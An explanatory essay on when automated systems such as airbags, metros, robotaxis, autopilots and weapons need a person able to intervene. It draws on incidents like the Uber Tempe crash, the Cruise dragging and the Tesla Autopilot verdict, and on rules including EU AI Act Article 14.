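Designers can use maintenance records to estimate how often an alarm is false. It is much harder to estimate how likely a pilot is to hesitate, because flight recorders don't capture doubt and pilots in simulators expect engines to fail. Such estimates can be far from reality, as was Boeing's assumption that airline crews would respond to a false MCAS activation within about three seconds. A calculation based on that assumption would have favoured leaving the correction to the pilots.

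The designer only needs to know which side of the inequality is larger, not the exact values. In the example near V1, the computer is the better choice for any hesitation rate above 4%, so it hardly matters whether the true rate is 10% or 20%. When the two losses are close, the calculation cannot settle the question, and the designer should say so instead of giving a precise figure.

Someone also has to choose what to count as a loss. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure for a nuclear plant with a ruptured steam generator tube, comparing levels 5, 6 and 7 on the scale of automation. Level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto an action, gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure. Level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, gave the lowest workload. The designers therefore still had to decide whether time or workload mattered more.

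### Situations with no term in the formula

On 8 March 2017, the captain of an MD-83 airliner taking off from Ypsilanti, Michigan, tried to raise the nose after reaching the decision speed, V1, but the aircraft did not respond. The NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019) explains that wind swirling around a nearby hangar had jammed part of the elevator while the aircraft was parked, and that no pre-flight check could have revealed it. The captain rejected the take-off, although the aircraft had passed V1. It left the end of the runway at about 115 miles per hour and stopped beyond the airport fence. None of the 116 people on board was seriously hurt.

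The NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* calls the captain's decision to reject the takeoff "timely and appropriate". It also credits the other pilot, a check airman, for following procedure after the captain called for the stop.

Inagaki's computer would not have interfered, because no engine alarm sounded. A computer that blocked every stop begun after V1 would have prevented the only action that could save this aircraft. Yet a designer who looked only at the overrun figures might reasonably want such a computer, because 58% of the overruns followed a stop begun after V1.

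An engine alarm does not guarantee that the engine is the only problem. Australian Aviation's *Freighter narrowly missed hitting airport safety vehicle, says ATSB* (2026) reports that a safety officer at Melbourne mistakenly drove a vehicle onto an active runway in February 2026 while a Boeing 737 freighter was taking off. The controller saw the vehicle and told the crew to stop. The crew began stopping at 257 km/h, just below the V1 of 261 km/h, according to Head Topics' *Boeing 737 aborts take-off at 257km/h after safety vehicle enters Melbourne runway*. If an engine alarm had sounded at that moment, a computer with authority to continue the takeoff might have accelerated towards the vehicle.

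A designer can add a term for surprises, as in the general accident formula, though its value is a guess. In the simplified example, the computer's advantage near V1 is 10 − 4 = 6. Suppose a surprise causes a loss of 1,000 when the computer is in charge and none when the pilot is. The pilot then becomes the better choice if surprises accompany more than 0.6% of alarms. Nobody can measure a rate that low for situations nobody has thought of. The calculation is therefore most trustworthy for a narrow authority over a well-understood danger, such as continuing a take-off after an engine alarm when it is too late to stop.

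### People who come to rely on the machine

The formula treats the pilot's hesitation rate as fixed, but people change their behaviour when they know that a machine may act. In one of Inagaki's experiments, 20 students used adaptive cruise control that could brake only gently. For three trials they had to notice for themselves when the car ahead was braking too hard for the system. In the next seven, they got an alert every time. In the eleventh trial the car ahead braked hard and no alert came, and the students responded significantly later because they had begun to wait for the alert instead of watching the road.

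That system only gave alerts, so the experiment does not show how much people would rely on a machine that takes control. Inagaki asked whether operators might become so reliant on adaptive automation that they are reluctant to act, and how people would respond to being overridden for safety reasons.

The effect on the calculation could be large. Suppose pilots in the simplified example get used to the computer handling alarms near V1, and their hesitation rate rises from 10% to 30% at all speeds. Far below V1, the pilot's expected loss rises from 1 to 3, while the computer's stays at 2. A designer who repeats the calculation with the new rate will give the computer authority there too, and pilots will have even less practice at making the decision.

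## Can a system be safe with nobody able to intervene?

If designers repeated that calculation every time pilots lost practice, they might eventually leave the pilot out. Millions of people already travel every day in machines with no operator on board. These machines are the hardest test of the claim that designers who leave out a person able to intervene are assuming that nothing unforeseen will happen.

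### Airbags and lifts

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, so the chance of a rescue by a person, *r* in the earlier accident formula, is zero. Designers lose nothing by leaving the driver out of the decision.

The designers of early airbags did not foresee everything. US rules required the bags to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a seat belt, and a bag that strong could kill a child or a small adult sitting close to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimates that frontal airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, and that they had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. In response to the deaths, carmakers made the bags less forceful and later added sensors that turn the bag off for a child, and regulators let some owners fit an off switch. People made these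 corrections over years, between crashes, because nobody can intervene while a bag is inflating.

A lift, by contrast, is safe because a spring clamps its brake shut unless an electric current holds it open. Engineers wire the safety switches, such as those on the doors and the speed governor, into one circuit. If any switch opens, the current stops and the brake closes. Any surprise that breaks the circuit therefore leads to the same safe state. This keeps *p*, the chance that the machine turns a surprise into an accident, close to zero.

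### Driverless metros

Metro trains can also stop safely almost anywhere, because the signalling keeps other trains at a distance. They run on their own track with no cross traffic. The main unexpected hazard is a person on the line, and Community of Metros' *Research* identifies entry to the track area as the highest risk to metro passengers. Many driverless lines therefore have platform doors that open only when a train is in place. An exception to stopping anywhere is a train on fire, which should normally carry on to the next station because passengers are hard to rescue from a smoky tunnel.

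On driverless metros, people in a control room watch the line and can halt the trains, and staff can board a broken-down train and drive it by hand. These metros therefore show that a system can be safe without a person on the spot, but not that it can be safe with nobody able to intervene.

UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 80 fully automated lines in 48 cities at the end of 2020. By 2023 they totaled 1,686 km, or 9% of the world's metro length, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. These figures don't measure safety. Railway Technology called the lines' safety records "enviable" in 2018 but gave no accident rate.

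Two accidents suggest that a human driver can prevent some accidents and cause others. In June 2019 an automated train in Yokohama, Japan, left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, hurting more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The train travelled about 25 metres and reached about 25 km/h, which would have taken roughly seven seconds, so an alert driver might well have stopped it. In May 2021 a worker driving an empty train by hand on a driverless line in Kuala Lumpur took it the wrong way and hit an automatic train full of passengers, and more than 200 people were hurt.

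Metros with drivers have had much worse accidents. In 1975 a London train ran into the end of a tunnel at Moorgate without braking, and 43 people died. But automatic protection against speeding can also work on trains with drivers, so accidents like Moorgate are a reason to add that protection rather than to remove the driver.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Driverless cars share the road with other traffic, so they encounter far more surprises than a metro train does. Waymo runs the largest driverless car service in the United States. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had, by estimate, over the same distance in the same areas.

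| Crashes in which somebody was hurt | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. That may explain why the gap is smallest for rear-end crashes, since a car that drives carefully can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

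Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the list so that others can repeat the analysis. It also raises the injury figures for human drivers because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The data cannot support much of a conclusion about deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over this distance.

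A separate study by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin.

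These results are strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim. Waymo's designers did not foresee everything that happened in 271 million miles, yet the cars hurt far fewer people than drivers with full authority would have. But the comparison is with ordinary drivers, who get tired, drunk and distracted. The claim is really about how the cars would have done with an attentive person able to stop them, and the results do not show that.

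### What the remote staff can do

When a Waymo car cannot work out how to proceed, for example around a blocked lane, it sends a question and its camera images to a remote worker, who can answer or suggest a path. The car still does all the steering and braking and may reject the suggestion. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee much the same in February 2026.

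In the terms used for other systems, the remote worker has some ability but no final authority. This makes sense for sudden dangers, because a person watching video over a phone network would often brake too late. It works less well when the car fails to detect that it needs help, because then it will not send a request.

Remote assistance can also fail when many cars ask for help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. A designer who plans for the average number of requests can therefore have too few staff when an emergency affects the whole fleet.

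### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide After California Calls Them An ‘Imminent Hazard’* (2026), the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident, so officers stopped the car by blocking it with their own.

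On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

By then, construction zones were a known problem. In May, seven Waymo cars had driven between the cones into closed lanes. The company paused freeway rides, recalled all 3,871 of its cars for a software update, and resumed the rides from late July. Waymo wrote in its recall filing that the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that he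 could see the signs, the lights and the police while the car sped up. He understood the danger but had no control over the brakes.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the November construction zone, so that incident would add nothing to an injury count. Waymo's comparison also uses human drivers from surface streets only, so the 82% figure is not evidence about freeways. Stopping is a worse fallback on a freeway, because a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash, while one that stops on a city street is usually just a nuisance.

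The ban also shows a kind of intervention that works better on driverless fleets than on human drivers. The cars all run the same software, so a fault in one is present in thousands, but one order can take them all off the freeway in a day. Waymo has continued its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which in effect puts a person with final authority back in the car in the one setting where its cars kept mishandling situations.

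### When the safe state did the damage

When something goes wrong, a driverless car should reach what carmakers call a *minimal risk condition*, which usually means stopping, either in place or after pulling over. A car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, did this in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, with terrible results.

A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over, then stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after that kind of crash, so it drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

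Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The car had no driver, and the manoeuvre took only seconds, so remote staff had almost no chance to stop it. The car had already stopped before the manoeuvre and should have stayed where it was.

A lift goes into the same safe state whatever the fault. Cruise's car had to choose between staying put and pulling over, and it needed accurate information about the crash to choose correctly. When the right safe state depends on what went wrong, a system can choose it only as reliably as it can diagnose the problem.

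California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The DMV said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and Cruise had not initially told officials about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into its driver-assistance programme.

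### Aircraft cannot stop

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait safely, as a lift can. It can fly level on autopilot for hours, but it will eventually run out of fuel, so a pilot or an automatic system has to land it.

In February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 205 people on board left the cockpit to use the toilet. Thirty-six seconds later, the co-pilot had a seizure, according to the Spanish investigators' report, as summarised in Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*. The co-pilot involuntarily pressed hard on a rudder pedal, and the autopilot corrected the turn. The captain tried the normal door code five times and then the emergency code before the co-pilot recovered enough to let him in. The aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with no pilot supervising it. In two of three similar cases the investigators examined, the autopilot disconnected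 after such movements, but a second pilot was in the cockpit to take over.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could fly long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this could be as safe as having both pilots at the controls. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

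The hardest problem was noticing that the lone pilot had become ill or fallen asleep. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation, and the researchers knew of no instrument that could do as well. A sleeping pilot may also be slow to take over, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, realise what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. In the simulator trials, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo periods. One lone pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport during a medical emergency, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot came back.

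The study does not prove that the idea is dangerous. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they plan to use. In one trial, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further than the study and says automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. It may be right, but the study cannot settle whether automation could ever do so, because the researchers did not have the manufacturers' designs.

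EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* quotes the agency as saying that airline flights with only one pilot on board are "not foreseeable in the next decade".

### A button that lands the aircraft

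For small aircraft, engineers have built something close to the missing safe state. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, talks to air traffic control and lands without a pilot. Anyone on board can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. More than 2,500 aircraft now have it, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded use in a real emergency.

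Garmin Autoland was first activated in service on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen, Colorado, had a cabin pressure problem. The system took over and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. It was designed mainly for pilots who could no longer fly, but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated.

The operator explained that the crew chose to leave the system on and monitor it because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, did not know why the pressure had dropped, and faced what the operator called the "binary (all-or-nothing)" function of the emergency systems. The crew therefore kept final authority throughout and used it to let the system continue. The landing is good evidence that the system can work outside tests, but not of how often it will. On its own, one success in one attempt is compatible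 with a true success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence.

Air taxis with no pilot on board would have to rely on systems like this one or on somebody on the ground. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) describes an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm just as its communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters its path. A remote operator may still have the right to choose the new route, but has no control authority without a working link.

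### When leaving the person out is reasonable

A system doesn't need a person able to intervene where nobody could act in time, or where the machine can reach a safe state without understanding what has gone wrong. A long safety record can also justify leaving the person out, even where neither condition fully holds. Waymo's record on city streets justifies it there, but not on freeways.

The claim holds where stopping is dangerous or impossible, where the machine must diagnose a situation correctly to find its safe state, and where a person would have had time to do better. How long the emergency lasts also determines where that person needs to be. Only somebody in or beside the Cruise car could have stopped it within a few seconds. A driver in a construction zone may have longer, so a remote worker who can stop the car might be enough if something alerts them.

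All of these systems, even the airbag, had people who could change the design or withdraw it from use. Such people act too late to help the first victim, but they can protect later ones if they use their authority. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials who could have stopped the automated debts carried on for years despite warnings. If designers remove the operator and nobody is able and willing to withdraw the system, the designers are assuming that nothing unforeseen will happen.

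## Who is held responsible, and what do the rules require?

After an accident, reporters and investigators usually start with whoever was nearest the controls. That person may have had much less power over what went wrong than the people who designed, bought or approved the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this mismatch after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

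Her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447. Two weeks after the meltdown, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The control room did not show the operators how much cooling water they had, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. After the Air France crash, American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the speed probes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

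Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and she accepts that the operators made mistakes. Her cases fit her idea unevenly. She says the Three Mile Island operators lacked the authority to correct the fault, but they had the authority to shut down a pump that was protecting the reactor. Thirteen other Airbus crews lost their speed readings while cruising and kept control. It seems fairer to ask whether a competent person with the same training and displays would probably have prevented the accident. If so, the operator deserves some of the blame, and the remaining question is how much others deserve.

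Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, and Elish infers that an operator is most likely to become a crumple zone when an accident gets publicity at once.

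### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did from the system's records.

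| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along that lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
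| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but she was partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept treating her as something new that was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up a history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators occasionally met them.

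The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second if avoiding a crash needed braking harder than 0.71 g. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it wanted to give the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

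The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much those limits mattered. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software identified the emergency. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force at once. Brakes take a moment to do that, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

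Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving, because both systems used radar on the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake unit could not choose between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

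### What Uber expected of the operator

With both automatic defences limited or off, the operator was the main protection. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car and split these jobs between them.

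By the test suggested above, Vasquez was not simply a crumple zone. She did not follow the required procedures. A television programme was streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

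But given the earlier evidence on monitoring, it was predictable that someone in Vasquez's position would stop watching the road. She had driven this loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

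The law treated these causes very differently. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and a county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers maintained that while the programme played, she was looking at a messaging app that Uber's staff used for work, Fox News reported. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but its records show no activity at the time. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

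Elish's idea fits the legal outcome better than it fits the crash. Vasquez was partly responsible because she had a working brake pedal and a duty to use it. But she was the only person who faced a criminal charge, even though Uber's engineers and managers had chosen to suppress the braking, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second operator.

### A jury divides the blame

In a civil case, a jury can give each party a percentage of the responsibility, as one did in August 2025 in a lawsuit against Tesla over a crash in Key Largo, Florida.

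On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but he pressed the accelerator and went 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts that both sides accepted. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee of them and never used its emergency brakes.

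Tesla had a strong case against the driver, McGee. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and knew that stopping for signs was his job. An expert for the victims conceded that McGee might have been distracted in an ordinary car too. Pressing the accelerator had also overridden the one limit the car imposed.

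The victims' lawyers concentrated on what Tesla knew and allowed. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In three months, McGee's car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. A strikeout locked him out of Autopilot, but he could cancel the lockout in seconds by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, and he often did. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the system in response to the strikeouts.

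Judge Beth Bloom let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). The Volvo test drivers gave a similar reason for not braking.

The jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) describes this as the first federal jury verdict over a fatal accident involving Autopilot. McGee had already settled with the victims. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

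The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Tesla had already made its main arguments in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025): the car had no defect, McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $127 million. In July 2026, business groups told the court that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

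If the verdict stands, makers of driver assistance will have a financial reason to consider how customers are likely to use it, as well as how the manual tells them to use it. The verdict won't determine how courts should divide responsibility in other cases. Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since then, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, and settlements set no precedent.

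### Two tests for meaningful human control

Courts divide responsibility after harm has occurred, but some philosophers have tried to state in advance what a system must be like for people to be fairly responsible for it. Their starting point is *meaningful human control*, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own.

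Their first test, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Their second, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for those actions.

Neither the tracking test nor the tracing test requires anyone to be able to intervene at the moment of action. An airbag can pass both, since it inflates for the reason its engineers had and they understand how it works. Giving a person a button does not guarantee meaningful control. The original MCAS software on the 737 MAX failed the tracking test when it acted on a false sensor reading, against every reason the pilots and Boeing had. It also did badly on the tracing test, since neither the pilots nor the regulators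 who assessed their training fully understood it.

At Tempe, Uber's software did not track the most obvious human reason, which was to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The operator understood that she was supposed to supervise, but Uber's engineers had decided that the car would withhold hard braking for a second without alerting her. Under the tracing test, the engineers are therefore responsible for that delay.

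The theory is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. McGee wanted to go 62 miles an hour, and the car responded to that reason instead of the reasons for its 45-mile limit. George and colleagues point out that an automated car might follow the driver's immediate reasons or the more distant ones of regulators and manufacturers. The tracking test needs a separate judgement about which of these should prevail. The tests also provide no measure of control, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether control was meaningful. Later work has tried to make the tests more practical. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, for example, propose that people's ability and authority should match their responsibility, the same balance as in the cruise-control example.

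A company could satisfy the tracing test on paper by naming one employee as the responsible person, which would create a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven guard against this by requiring that the person understand the system, but an outsider may find it hard to check whether they do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, turns some of this into law. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI for selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding claims for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

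- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses cases where someone has responsibility but no power.

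Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

Many of the accidents described so far would fall outside the Act anyway. It excludes military systems and leaves cars, aircraft and trains largely to their own safety laws. A European version of Robodebt might also fall outside it, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and spreading a year's income over 26 fortnights is such a rule. But EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made wholly by machine.

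Where Article 14 applies, it specifies what providers must enable the overseer to do, but not how well or how quickly. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks weakest, since the Volvo experiment showed that people can know a machine's limits and still fail to act. The stop button requirement relies on the system having a safe state, which is a reasonable assumption for software that sorts job applications but harder to justify for software that manages a power grid.

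### Weapons

The US Defense Department issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons, provided that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has preferred this wording to "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon, even if nobody can stop it afterwards.

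The directive also requires weapons to finish their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request more input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exempt weapons include human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. The Aegis system is allowed to fire by itself for the same reason.

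No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules. The agreement creates no new duties yet. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

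### Aircraft

Aviation rules are much more specific. US law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" on it. Elish notes that courts have consistently treated that authority as the basis of liability. Certification rules require manufacturers to give pilots some of the means to exercise that authority.

Since 2006 the American standard for autopilots on large aircraft has required a control on each pilot's control wheel that quickly disconnects the autopilot, and distinct visual and audible warnings when it disconnects. The cockpit must display the current mode and any change of mode. The autopilot also "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew push against it, as happened at Nagoya.

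This standard would not have stopped MCAS, which was not part of the autopilot. An older rule for other automatic flight controls requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way. A manufacturer can therefore comply by providing a switch. The 737 MAX had such switches, but pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS.

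Elish argues that certification has a deeper gap. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The guidance she cites is for small aircraft, not airliners like the Air France A330. Her point still holds for the 737 MAX, because Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct a false activation quickly. It holds less well for the rules on confusing modes and override forces, which treat the interaction between crew and autopilot as part of the design.

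### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some forbid decisions made entirely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require officials' contribution to be meaningful. Green objects that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. People follow bad advice, and when they override the algorithm they often make the decision worse.

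Green's second objection is that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when officials follow them. A government can adopt a faulty or unfair algorithm and defend it by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The rule then makes the system look acceptable without making it safer, and shifts the blame from the agency and the vendor to the official who makes the decision. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

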